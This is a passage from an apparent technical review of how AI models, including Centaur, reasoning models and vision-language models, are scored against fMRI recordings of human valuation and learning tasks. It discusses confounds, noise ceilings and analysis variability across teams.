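A vision model could appear to track value just by responding to the amount of red on the screen. The loss is shown in red, with one digit for losses of 5 to 9 and two for losses of 10 to 20. The number of digits correlates with value at 0.57 in the first version and 0.72 in the second, ignoring the sign.

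The figures in the table assume a λ of 2, but the average participant was less loss-averse. At the average λ values that Brochard and colleagues found, the correlation between gain and value rises to about 0.80 in the first version and 0.69 in the second. The correlation also varies between people. With gains of 10 to 40, it is 2 / √(4 + λ²), which gives 0.90 for the least loss-averse person in the study by Tom and colleagues and 0.28 for the most loss-averse. The same number-reading model would therefore score very differently on different participants.

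The standard remedy is to add nuisance regressors, quantities that a researcher fits first so that the model gets no credit for them. Here the researcher would predict the voxel's activity from the gain, subtract that prediction and score the model on the remainder. In the first version, the gain accounts for 85 of the 170 units of variance, so 85 remain, and a model that uses only the gain scores zero.

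The remainder, however, depends entirely on the loss, so a model that uses only the loss would predict it perfectly. The researcher has to remove the loss as well, which leaves 170 − 85 − 85 = 0. Value in this example is an exact weighted sum of the two printed numbers, so removing both also removes value, and even a model that computed value correctly would score zero.

This problem affects any account that treats value as a weighted sum of gain and loss, whatever the weights. More participants or a better scanner would not solve it. But researchers can get some evidence about value from the dataset in at least three ways.

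- **Fix the weights.** An ordinary encoding model can weight gain and loss however it likes. A stricter test would take λ from a person's choices and ask whether activity falls with losses λ times as steeply as it rises with gains. Tom and colleagues found that people who were more loss-averse in their choices also had a larger difference between the two slopes in the striatum and several other areas. *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients* also found a link between individual loss aversion and brain responses in the NARPS data.
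- **Score only what a weighted sum cannot explain.** Uncertainty about a choice is an example, because it peaks when a gamble's value is near zero and falls on either side. The same reanalysis found that the brain encodes value and uncertainty together. Uncertainty would survive the removal of gain and loss, but a model that predicted it would have shown only that it can tell hard choices from easy ones.
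- **Compare the two groups.** Both groups saw the 96 gambles with an even gain from 10 to 20. A model that only reads numbers has to predict the same response in both groups, while a model that adapts to the range of offers can predict a difference.

The comparison between groups is the most promising because the numbers on the screen are identical. But it compares different people, and the evidence for a difference in brain activity is weak. Brochard and colleagues found that the group with smaller gains encoded gains more strongly in only one of the five areas, with a p-value of 0.032 before any correction for testing several areas.

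Analyses also need nuisance regressors for button presses and response times. Participants used a different finger for each of the four answers, so activity related to finger movements can correlate with value. Each gamble disappeared as soon as the participant answered, and Tom and colleagues found that people took longest over gambles they were indifferent to. Those gambles therefore stayed on the screen longer, which changes activity in visual areas even if those areas don't represent value.

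### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes how 70 teams of other researchers analysed the recordings. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, and all but one had published fMRI research before. Each hypothesis was that activity in a particular region would rise or fall with gains or losses. The teams used their normal methods, and no two analysed the data in the same way. For each hypothesis, they answered yes or no to whether the data significantly supported it.

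The table gives the percentage of teams that answered yes to each of the first eight hypotheses.

| Predicted effect | Gains 10–40 | Gains 5–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity rises with gains | 37% | 21% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with gains | 23% | 33% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity falls with losses | 84% | 33% |
| Amygdala activity rises with losses | 6% | 6% |

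The ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses in the group with smaller gains, also got a yes from 6% of teams. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (an even split would be 50%). The low figures for gains are striking because a response to gains in these two regions is a standard finding about value in the brain.

Researchers overestimated how many teams would report each effect. The organisers ran prediction markets on this question, and the average final price implied 60% of teams when team members traded and 69% when outsiders did. The true average was 28%.

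The teams disagreed for several reasons. The strongest predictor of a yes was how smooth a team's brain map was, meaning how much its analysis blurred activity across neighbouring voxels. The choice of software and the method of correcting for many simultaneous tests also seemed to matter, but a second statistical check did not consistently support these two effects. About half of the teams used the organisers' preprocessed recordings, and this made no significant difference to their answers.

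For the hypotheses about gains in the group with larger gains, seven teams produced maps showing the opposite pattern to most others. Four had not properly separated the effect of the gain from the brain's general response to seeing any gamble. Parts of the value regions become less active during a demanding task, so mixing the two effects can reverse the apparent response to gains.

Most teams' results were more alike than their answers suggest. Before applying its cut-off for significance, each team had a map with a number for every voxel. Within the largest cluster of similar teams, these maps had average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. Across all pairs of teams, the range was 0.18 to 0.52. When the organisers combined the maps statistically, they found significant activity somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except the ninth.

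Later work has emphasized this agreement. *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them* (2023) displayed the teams' maps with weaker results faded instead of deleted, and found that most teams had similar patterns of activity at different strengths. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual practice of hiding everything below the cut-off makes fMRI look less reproducible than it is. The cut-off explains much of the disagreement, since two nearly identical maps can fall on opposite sides of it, but it doesn't explain the maps that ran in opposite directions.

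All the teams analysed the same recordings, so their results are not independent and combining their maps requires care. The organisers allowed for this dependence in their combined analysis. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* is a later study of the same statistical problem that uses the full maps of 55 teams.

### What a benchmark would have to fix

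An encoding score avoids one cause of the disagreement because it is continuous and needs no significance cut-off. But it still depends on the earlier steps of the analysis. The same AI model can get two different scores if one laboratory blurs the data more than another or estimates the response to each gamble differently.

Supplying preprocessed recordings is not enough, because later analysis choices can also change the results. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* (Bowring, Nichols and Maumet, 2021) analysed three other public datasets with up to three common software packages, swapping one stage of the analysis at a time. The stage that affected the results most differed between datasets. In the dataset closest to valuation, where people earned money by pumping up a balloon that could burst, the largest differences came from how each package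 modelled the expected brain response to an event. The packages' methods for removing slow drifts in the signal made almost no difference.

A valuation benchmark should therefore supply one estimated response per gamble, region and person, along with the code that produced it. Scores would then be comparable, but the chosen analysis could still be wrong, and a model could rank first only because it suits that analysis. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues recommend analysing complex datasets in several ways. A benchmark could do this by releasing the responses from a handful of reasonable analyses and reporting whether models rank the same in all of them.

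Blurring needs particular care because some value regions are small. In the organisers' own check, the ventral striatum contained 173 two-millimetre voxels, about 1.4 cubic centimetres, compared with 3,402 for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The teams' maps had an average smoothness of almost 10 millimetres, about the width of the ventral striatum. With that much blurring, a score for the ventral striatum would partly reflect activity in the surrounding tissue, so the benchmark's main analysis should use unblurred data.

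## The two-step task and Centaur: a language model scored on recordings of learning from reward

Unlike the mixed-gambles recordings, recordings of the two-step task can show how a brain learns from reward. Participants make two choices in a row, see whether they won, and can use what they learn on the next trial. The screen never shows the value of each option, so they have to work it out from experience. Researchers have already scored a large language model, Centaur, on fMRI recordings of 94 people doing this task.

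### How the task works

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, scanned 17 people doing an early version of the two-step task. Each participant first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. The choice led to one of two second screens, which differed in colour. Each option led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%, and these odds stayed fixed. Each second screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those four chances drifted slowly and independently over the 201 trials, so participants had to keep learning.

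Another version makes the logic easier to follow with a story about spaceships, planets and aliens. Suppose spaceship A usually flies to the red planet and spaceship B to the blue one. A player takes A but lands on the blue planet, trades with an alien there and finds treasure.

A player who learns by habit is now more likely to take A again, because taking A ended in treasure. A player who plans is more likely to take B, because the generous alien lives on the blue planet and B usually goes there. Say the player had given every alien a 50% chance of paying and now gives this one 60%. A planner values each spaceship by the best alien on each planet, weighted by the chance of landing there:

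- Spaceship A: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53
- Spaceship B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

The two kinds of learner differ only after an unusual flight:

| Last trial | Habit-like learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | more likely to repeat | more likely to repeat |
| Usual planet, no treasure | more likely to switch | more likely to switch |
| Other planet, treasure | more likely to repeat | more likely to switch |
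| Other planet, no treasure | more likely to switch | more likely to repeat |

Researchers call the habit-like method model-free and the planning method model-based. Here, "model" means the player's knowledge of where each first choice leads, not an AI model.

In the study by Daw and colleagues, people's choices reflected a mixture of habit-like and planned values, with median weights of 61% and 39%. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected reward prediction errors based on both kinds of value, and those based on planned values had more influence in people who planned more. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed a similar but weaker pattern.

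Feher da Silva and colleagues (2023), who made the recordings later used to test Centaur, dispute this account. They argue that flaws in earlier analyses probably produced the apparent mixture, and they found no evidence of habit-like prediction errors in the ventral striatum. A benchmark that scored models against either theory's prediction errors would therefore assume that a disputed theory is correct. An encoding model avoids this assumption because it predicts the recorded activity itself.

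The wording of the instructions matters too. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain. The researchers concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave causes for what happened. In the recordings used for Centaur, some people were given a story about magic carpets and others an abstract version. If some of those given the abstract version misunderstood the rules, a model that learns from the same trials under the correct rules may predict their brain activity less well, even if it computes value as people usually do.

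### Psych-101 and Centaur

Researchers who study choices now have the kind of large shared dataset that researchers who study the brain's value regions lack. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues describe Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They selected experiments with public trial-by-trial data and rewrote each one by hand as text. A typical entry gives the instructions and then one participant's whole session, including what they saw, which keys they pressed and what they won. The experiments include gambles, slot machines with unknown odds, memory tests and several versions of the two-step task.

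Psych-101 contains no brain data and excludes experiments that do not translate well into text. Most of its participants come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The paper's earlier version, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), invited contributions to a successor, Psych-201, which would have more kinds of experiment and more information about each participant. It described Psych-201 as a complement to the benchmarks that neuroscientists are building, so the new dataset would still focus on behaviour.

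Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and added trainable ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the total. They trained these on Psych-101 to predict each participant's next response, ignoring errors on the rest of the text. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They measured how well each model predicted choices by the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. The table shows the averages for new participants in the Psych-101 experiments and for a two-step experiment with the magic-carpet story, which was not in the training data. The last column converts the magic-carpet score into the typical probability the model gave to the person's choice.

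| | Psych-101, new participants | Magic-carpet two-step task | Typical probability, magic carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama, without the extra training | 0.58 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Cognitive models | 0.56 | 0.61 | 54% |
| Guessing between two options | n/a | 0.69 | 50% |

The cognitive model for the two-step task is a formula that mixes habit-like and planned values. It was at a disadvantage in the magic-carpet comparison because Binz and colleagues set its parameters using data from people who had played the spaceship version. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), a critique of Centaur, reports a score of 0.59 for a similar formula fitted to some participants in the two-step study and tested on others. Centaur still predicts the choices better, but by a smaller margin.

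### How the brain test worked

Binz and colleagues then asked whether training on choices had also made the model's internal activity a better predictor of brain activity. They used the recordings by Feher da Silva and colleagues, in which each of the 94 participants made 300 choices over 150 trials. Centaur's training data had included the two-step task, but neither the magic-carpet story nor the abstract version.

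They gave the model each participant's session as text and read out its internal activity before each choice and after each outcome. Each layer of the model has thousands of units, so they reduced its activity to the fewest components that together held 95% of the variance. For the brain data, they estimated each voxel's response to each moment (for example, the outcome of trial 10) and averaged the voxels within each region. According to their Methods, they used the 2018 Schaefer atlas, in a version that divides the cortex into 100 regions, and also tested regions below the cortex.

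For each person and region, they fitted a separate regularised regression from the model's components to the brain responses, using two of the three scanning blocks for fitting and the remaining one for testing. The headline score is the average encoding score over all regions and people, a total of 11,374 correlations (121 regions per person).

The published results for this test are curves with one point per layer and no printed values. Da Pelo and colleagues put Centaur's peak at about 0.37. Llama scored lower than Centaur at every layer tested, and the cognitive model scored substantially lower than both. The graph also includes a network with the same design as Llama but random weights.

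Binz and colleagues report no noise ceiling for the two-step recordings, so 0.37 is as hard to interpret as the 0.355 from *NeuroCogMap*, which also came from two-step decisions. The only noise ceiling they report for brain data is for a separate test on people reading sentences.

### Why the usual ceiling does not work here

The two-step task has no true repeats, because the meaning of a trial depends on everything that came before it. Trials don't repeat across people either, because each participant's choices create a different history.

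Binz and colleagues had a similar problem with choices. Most experiments in Psych-101 have trials that depend on earlier ones, so they could estimate a ceiling for only two, one on gambles and one on choices between money now and money later. In both, Centaur scored well above the estimated ceiling because it used patterns across a person's trials, which the estimate had treated as noise. When the researchers gave Centaur each trial on its own, its score fell to about half of the ceiling, roughly level with the cognitive models.

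The same could happen with brain recordings if the response to a reward depends on recent rewards.

One substitute is to group trials by type, such as an unusual transition followed by a reward, and test whether the average response in some blocks predicts the average in the others. But the most informative types are rare. With 150 trials, a 30% chance of an unusual transition and roughly even odds of winning, each person has only about 22 trials of this type, or seven or eight per block. Researchers could pool these trials across people, but that would treat individual differences as noise.

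### What an average over the whole brain can hide

Training on human choices made a language model's activity a better predictor of brain activity during this task. But the result is an average over 121 regions, most of which are not value regions, so it cannot show that Centaur values options more like people do.

Suppose that Centaur beat Llama by an average of 0.02 across 121 regions, ten of which were value regions. The overall average would be the same if the value regions did not improve at all and the other 111 improved by an average of 0.022, or if only the value regions improved, by an average of 0.24.

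In some results that Binz and colleagues report by region, Centaur predicted activity best in the left motor cortex. They suggest this is because participants answered with their right hand and Centaur is good at predicting their choices. Centaur also beat Llama and the cognitive model in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum where the original study had found a prediction-error signal, and the pattern was similar in the medial prefrontal cortex. These regional scores come from layer 20, but the other layers gave similar results, so the choice of layer does not explain Centaur's advantage.

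This is the best evidence that the improvement extends to value regions. But Centaur also had the advantage in sensory and motor regions, so its training did not specifically improve the prediction of value signals. The researchers blurred the images with a 6-millimetre filter, so some of the accumbens score could come from neighbouring tissue.

A benchmark built on these recordings could report each value region separately without losing much precision. If each test block contains 50 trials with three measurements each, the correlation for one person and region has a standard error of about 0.08. Averaging over 94 people reduces this to about 0.01, so the benchmark could detect differences of a few hundredths between models in a single region.

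*Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) reports fMRI recordings of 179 people doing a variant of the two-step task. Their value signals varied markedly with how they controlled their behaviour. A model could therefore score well on average while fitting only the planners, or only the people who rely on habit. With 94 participants, researchers could group people by their choices and score the model on each group separately.

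### What a model can earn by reading the history

The text that Centaur receives contains the participant's full record of choices and rewards up to that point. This is fair in one sense, because the participant also experienced those trials. But a regression can turn this record into something that looks like value, even if Centaur never computes value.

The latest reward alone goes a long way. Take a region that tracks the reward prediction error exactly, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose the chosen alien has a 35% chance of paying on half of the trials and a 65% chance on the other half, and the player knows which. The error at the outcome is the reward minus the chance of winning:

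| Chance of winning | Error after a win | Error after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| 65% | +0.35 | −0.65 |

The variance of the reward is 0.25, because the player wins half the time overall. The variance of the error and its covariance with the reward are both 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so the correlation between reward and error is √(0.2275 / 0.25), or about 0.95. A model whose activity reflects only whether the last sentence mentioned treasure would get almost the full score for this region.

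The two-step task has an advantage over the mixed gambles, where removing the printed amounts could also remove value. In this example, removing the reward leaves about 9% of the variance in the prediction error, which comes from what the player expected. That is a small signal to detect in noisy recordings, but it distinguishes a model that represents expected reward from one that represents only wins.

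Earlier rewards can account for much of the rest. In the simplest learning rule, a player moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With α = 0.3, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its past rewards: 30% of the latest, 21% of the one before, then 15%, 10% and so on. A regression also produces weighted sums, so if a model's activity only retains the last few rewards, the regression can compute the value from them.

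Centaur and Llama read the same text, so access to the history cannot by itself explain why Centaur scored higher. But training on choices could have made recent choices and rewards more prominent in Centaur's activity, and therefore more likely to be kept when the activity was reduced to components covering 95% of the variance. The two models may also have ended up with different numbers of components, since the reduction fixed the share of variance rather than the number of components.

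Centaur's large lead over the cognitive model is even weaker evidence about value. The cognitive model tracks little besides a few values, while a language model's activity also reflects which key the person is about to press and whether the current moment is a choice or an outcome. Binz and colleagues describe one regression per person and region, which suggests that each regression covered both choices and outcomes. Visual and motor areas respond differently to the two, so a model could score well in those areas just by distinguishing choices from outcomes.

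Researchers could settle much of this by predicting the same recordings from a simple baseline that includes only the kind of moment, the key pressed, and the last ten or so choices, transitions and rewards. If Centaur predicted activity in the accumbens or medial prefrontal cortex better than this baseline, it would have to be contributing more than a record of events. The network with random weights is a partial control of this kind, because its activity also varies with the text it receives. But random weights may scramble the history so much that a regression cannot recover it, which would make that network easier to beat than the baseline.

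### The critique by Da Pelo and colleagues

Da Pelo and colleagues object to inferring that a model shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour, an inference they call the ascription fallacy. They point out that Centaur's training rewarded it for matching people's choices by any mechanism. They make the same objection to the brain test, arguing that a model's activity and a brain's can correlate because both respond to the same task.

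Da Pelo and colleagues supported the argument with two experiments on the two-step task. In the first, they gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the task's rewards and measured how well the models predicted 300 human decisions. Llama 4 Maverick did best, with a negative log-likelihood of about 0.54, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst, at about 0.58. Centaur's published score was 0.51. They conclude that a model can closely match human choices without being trained on Psych-101.

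This experiment is weaker than it looks because the file included the current trial's outcomes. A model could look up which alien would give a reward before choosing, which no participant could do. When the researchers removed that information, the scores worsened to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. The researchers also estimated these models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Centaur's score came directly from its internal probabilities, so they advise caution in comparing these scores with Centaur's.

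The second experiment used the recordings by Feher da Silva and colleagues. At each decision, three of the language models wrote a choice and predicted activity levels for 14 brain regions, nine of them visual and five in the thalamus and striatum. The written predictions correlated with the recorded activity at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

These numbers are far above Centaur's 0.37, but they measure something else. Centaur's score measures how well the model predicts the rise and fall of a region's activity from one moment to the next. The scores in the critique measure how well the model predicts which regions are more active than others at a single moment. Visual areas are strongly active whenever someone looks at a screen, so the pattern across regions hardly changes between trials.

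The instructions also gave the models the pattern in advance. They included two examples of activity in the 14 regions, one for each step of the first trial, and the two examples correlate at 0.89 across the regions. A program that copied the first example as its prediction for the second step would score 0.89 on that step without using any other information about the trial. Copying the same numbers for every trial would be useless under Centaur's method, because a constant prediction cannot follow changes over time.

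Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their test is not a strict replication, the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable, and the models may partly have reproduced the example. Their test used no internal activity and no regression. They also describe Centaur's regions as coming from the Harvard-Oxford atlas. However, Centaur's Methods section lists the Schaefer atlas for the main analysis, and Binz and colleagues used Harvard-Oxford to define the accumbens.

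The experiment does support the narrower point that a high correlation with brain data means little until one knows what a trivial predictor would score, and this applies to Centaur too. But the experiment does not show that an ordinary language model would match Centaur under Centaur's own method, and the comparison with Llama is evidence that at least one such model would not.

Da Pelo and colleagues also rate Centaur's design against four features of human learning and credit it with only one, the ability to hold information between a choice and its outcome. They say it lacks another, updating values after each reward, because its weights stay fixed during the task. This is debatable, since a network with fixed weights can still carry a value estimate in its activity that changes as it processes more of the session. Researchers could look for such an estimate in Centaur and test whether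 it predicts activity in the accumbens after removing the effect of the latest reward. Centaur's trained weights are public, so other teams can generate the internal activity needed for this test.

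## Video games with unknown rules: reasoning models scored on recordings of goal pursuit

Reaching a goal in a video game can take dozens of moves, compared with two choices in the two-step task, and a player who doesn't know the rules must first work out what the goal is. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned 32 people while each learned six such games. Two groups have since used these recordings to score large AI models. Both found that general-purpose models predict brain activity better than agents built to play the games, but the scores may have little to do with the players' goals.

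### Learning the rules in the scanner

The games take place on a small grid. In Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door without touching wandering creatures. Bait adds deadly holes, which the player can fill by pushing boxes into them. In Lemmings, the player digs tunnels to lead walking creatures past hazards and loses a few points for each dig. Five of the six games were the same for everyone.

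Participants knew none of this at the start. Every object appeared as a coloured square with an abstract symbol, and the experimenters told participants that the colours and symbols gave no clues about the rules. A player had to watch or touch an orange square to learn whether it was a key or an enemy.

Each game had nine levels, and later levels introduced new objects or new effects. A level lasted 60 seconds and restarted whenever the player won or died. Each person played for 54 minutes in total while the scanner recorded their brain activity every two seconds. They earned a bonus based on their best winning score on one randomly chosen level.

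A key looks the same on the screen throughout a game, but it has no value to players, and doesn't become a goal, until they learn what it does. In principle, researchers can use the recordings to separate what an object looks like from what it is worth to the player. The time limit makes this harder, because participants moved on after 60 seconds even if they had never won. This happened on about 24% of levels, from 7% in Zelda to 46% in Chase, a game about catching birds that flee. On those levels, researchers can't tell when, or whether, the player understood the rules.

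### The original study: learning as theory-building

Tomov and colleagues tested theory-based reinforcement learning, a strong form of the model-based learning that planners use in the two-step task. In this account, the learner builds an intuitive theory of the game, which covers the kinds of objects in it, what happens when they touch and what counts as winning. An AI agent called EMPA learns this way, using Bayesian inference to update its beliefs about the rules and then planning with them.

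The study found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents the player's current theory. Activity related to changes in the theory appeared in the prefrontal cortex and in two visual areas, the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus. When the theory changed, its representation briefly strengthened. Further analysis suggested that information flowed from the prefrontal areas to the visual ones during these changes. Tomov and colleagues concluded that the theory shapes predictions in the visual areas, and that errors in those predictions lead the player to revise the theory.

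*Reason to Play*, the May 2026 study of reasoning models, found seven errors in the earlier study's code for a deep Q-network (DDQN), an agent it compared with EMPA. DDQN learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward, but one error let it explore only two of its six actions. In the 2026 study's own comparison, EMPA's theory still predicted brain activity better than DDQN in 19 of 23 areas. Both sets of scores were below about 0.01, so the result supports ranking EMPA above DDQN but doesn't show that either explains much of the activity.

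### How well the models play

*Reason to Play* tested eight large reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Five were versions of Qwen3.5 and three were DeepSeek models. Each model received the game as text, with the colour and position of every object, and chose a move. Its input also included its own reasoning from earlier steps.

The researchers compared these models with EMPA and two deep-learning agents, an improved DDQN and EfficientZero. EfficientZero learns to predict the effects of its moves and uses the predictions to plan. Both deep-learning agents trained on the games. EMPA started with a simulator for planning and the basic vocabulary in which the games are written.

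The table shows how many steps each kind of player needed to win a level the first time and to win it again. The first column averages the typical figure for each game and covers only levels the player won.

| Player | Steps to first win | Steps to win again |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 61–121 | 45–88 |
| EMPA | 312 | 34 |
| EfficientZero | 173 | 40 |
| DDQN | 4,657 | 189 |

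The reasoning models came closest to people in how quickly they discovered a solution. The best of them, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of levels, compared with 64% for EMPA and 28% for DDQN. The smallest Qwen model solved 11%. People won about 76% of levels at least once, but this comparison favours them because the AI models had to win a level twice in a row before they could try the next one. EfficientZero's figures in the table also overstate its overall play, since it rarely got past the third level.

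People got much faster once they knew how to win. Some of the reasoning models instead repeated their first winning route exactly, even after writing down a shorter one. This was common in the smaller Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

The models solved far fewer levels when the researchers removed earlier reasoning from the models' input. The share solved fell to between 13% and 31%, and DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 65% to 18%. The brain comparison used the models in a similar condition, without any written reasoning.

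### Scoring the models on the brain recordings

For the brain comparison, the models processed text records of human play instead of playing the games themselves. The researchers gave each model a text version of what the human player saw at one moment, along with a record of earlier moments. They then recorded the model's internal activity at the last input token, before it wrote anything. They reset the model between moments, so the text was its only source of information about earlier play.

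The encoding models predicted each brain measurement from the AI model's activity four to ten seconds earlier, to allow for the slow blood response. The encoding models also used the keys pressed, the game and level, and the time as inputs, but the researchers scored only the AI model's contribution. The researchers fitted the encoding models on two-thirds of each game's levels and tested them on the rest. The main results cover 21 of the participants and seven of the reasoning models. They exclude the largest Qwen model, which was too expensive to run for this analysis.

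In visual areas, the best reasoning models scored about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best learning agent, EfficientZero, stayed below 0.015. The reasoning models scored about 0.04 in the middle and inferior frontal gyri, on the outer surface of the frontal lobes. *Reason to Play* shows the scores for the striatum only in a graph, but describes a smaller version of the same pattern, with the reasoning models again scoring roughly ten times higher than the agents. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, an earlier version of the work by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, found a similar advantage in the areas that the original study had linked to theories.

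These scores are very low. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variance, and 0.04 for less than 0.2%. But they are unlikely to be due to chance. Each test used about 566 measurements per person, so the score for one voxel in one person, averaged over the three tests, has a standard error of roughly 0.024. Averaging over 21 people reduces this to about 0.005. As with the mixed gambles, researchers can use the recordings to rank models across a group but can't learn much from them about any one person.

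The headline scores use each participant's best layer, which inflates them because a model with dozens of layers has many chances to score well by luck. This is unlikely to explain the size of the gap, because a small Qwen model still scored about ten times higher than the agents when the researchers used the same middle layer for every participant and a simpler regression.

Two further controls help to show where the scores come from:

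- **Untrained models.** The researchers gave three Qwen models random weights. The trained versions scored 6.4 to 6.9 times higher, while the untrained ones did about as well as the learning agents. The design of the network is therefore not enough to produce the result.
- **Shuffled play.** The researchers took the activity of the model that predicted the brain best and shuffled its order within an attempt, a level or a game. Scores fell substantially in every group of areas, so this model was following the play from moment to moment and not just recognising which game was on.

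Larger models did not predict brain activity better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model that uses only some of its weights at a time, predicted it best in every group of brain areas. It outscored the DeepSeek models, which played the games better.

### The score reflects the state of the game

The most informative results in *Reason to Play* came from two changes to the models' input that had little effect on the scores. Halving the record of earlier moments in one Qwen model's input barely changed the scores, and cutting it to a tenth lowered them modestly. The researchers also varied how much the instructions told three Qwen models about the game, which hardly affected the scores.

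Players learn the rules gradually, over many attempts. If the encoding score depended on the model learning them in a similar way, removing 90% of the record should have lowered the score sharply, and explaining the game should have raised it. The researchers conclude that the score reflects how the model represents the current state of the game, given the last few moments, and not learning or planning.

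Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment's design. The models couldn't write out a plan, and without written reasoning they played badly, so the experiment can't show whether a model's planning resembles a person's. The test with the shortened record is stronger evidence, because the model could have used the longer record and apparently gained little from it.

A model could score high on these recordings without representing the value of anything in the game. The position of a key, for example, can help predict activity in visual areas whether or not the model represents the key as a goal. The nuisance regressors in *Reason to Play* did not include basic descriptions of the screen, such as the number of objects and their positions and speeds. A baseline with these quantities would show how much the reasoning models add to the text they were given. The comparison with untrained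 models only partly controls for the contribution of that text, as with Centaur.

Restarts in the existing data can be used to test whether brain responses reflect knowledge of the rules. When a player dies and the level begins again, the opening screen is often identical, but the player may now know, for example, that the orange square is the key. A model that represents only the screen predicts the same brain response both times. Researchers would need to compare restarts that followed similar outcomes, because the brain's response to dying or winning would overlap with its response to the new screen.

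The recordings could also support a more direct test of value. EMPA calculates how much reward a player can expect under EMPA's current theory of the game. Researchers could test whether this expected reward predicts activity in the striatum after accounting for the screen, the key presses and the latest reward. They could then test whether a reasoning model's activity also predicts striatal activity after the same controls. Neither 2026 study scores expected reward separately.

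### Vision-language models and action models

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used the recordings of all 32 people to compare two vision-language models, which take images and text, with two action models, which developers had trained further to operate software. For each brain measurement, a model received a prompt with four frames from the participant's own game and wrote a response. The researchers extracted the model's internal activity at the end of the response, fitted the encoding models on five games and tested them on the sixth.

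The main text reports scores several times higher than those in *Reason to Play*, but only because it averages over voxels that scored at least 0.05. The appendix gives results for the whole cortex, including one analysis that also corrects for similarity between successive brain measurements. The table shows the main model of each type beside the two baselines.

| Analysis | Vision-language | Action | EMPA | DDQN |
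|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, voxels at 0.05 or more, no prompt | 0.264 | 0.271 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Main text, same cut-off, with prompts | 0.358 | 0.348 | n/a | n/a |
| Appendix, voxels above 0.05, no prompt | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.112 | 0.094 |
| Appendix, whole cortex, corrected | 0.030–0.033 | 0.033–0.035 | 0.024 | not given |

The 0.05 cut-off inflates average scores, even for a model with no relation to the brain. A held-out game provides about 270 measurements, so such a model would score above 0.05 in about a fifth of voxels by chance. Its average score in those voxels would be about 0.08 if the researchers applied the cut-off to each game separately and the measurements were independent. DDQN's score of 0.097 is not far above that.

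The first and third rows also appear to describe the same comparison, but the vision-language model's scores differ by a factor of two. Oota and colleagues do not explain why. The whole-cortex row is the safest to rely on because it involves no selection of voxels. In that row, the general-purpose models still beat EMPA at all five layers tested, but by only about 0.006 to 0.011.

It is also unclear whether the models' features changed within a level. The methods describe a new set of features for every two-second measurement, but a passage in the appendix describes the features as constant within each level. If the appendix description applies to the brain scores, they can reflect only differences between levels, not how a player responds to events within one.

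### Action prompts and reasoning prompts

Oota and colleagues used two main prompts. The action prompt told the model that it was controlling the player and asked for its next move. The reasoning prompt asked it to analyse the objects, their positions, and the possible threats and goals. To find out whether the prompts produced different information about the brain, the researchers fitted encoding models with the activity from each prompt alone and from both together:

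unique to action = R²(both) − R²(reasoning alone)

Here R² is the share of variance explained on held-out data. Swapping the two prompts gives the part unique to reasoning, and the rest is shared.

| Share of variance | Vision-language model | Action model |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts together | 0.096 | 0.105 |
| Unique to action | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Unique to reasoning | 0.013 | −0.005 |
| Shared | 0.071 | 0.082 |

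For the vision-language model, the two prompts contributed equally. For the action model, the action prompt contributed more, and adding the reasoning prompt made predictions slightly worse. This can happen when extra features lead a regression to fit noise, which makes it less accurate on new data. The imbalance was largest in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. Oota and colleagues suggest that training on actions had already given the model most of what the reasoning prompt could add.

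This evidence is modest because the difference between the action model's two unique shares had a p-value of 0.032 and, in both models, most of the variance was shared. A second pair of models trended in the same direction, but they came from different families, so they differed in more than their training on actions. The prompts also overlap, because the reasoning prompt ends by asking which action the model would recommend.

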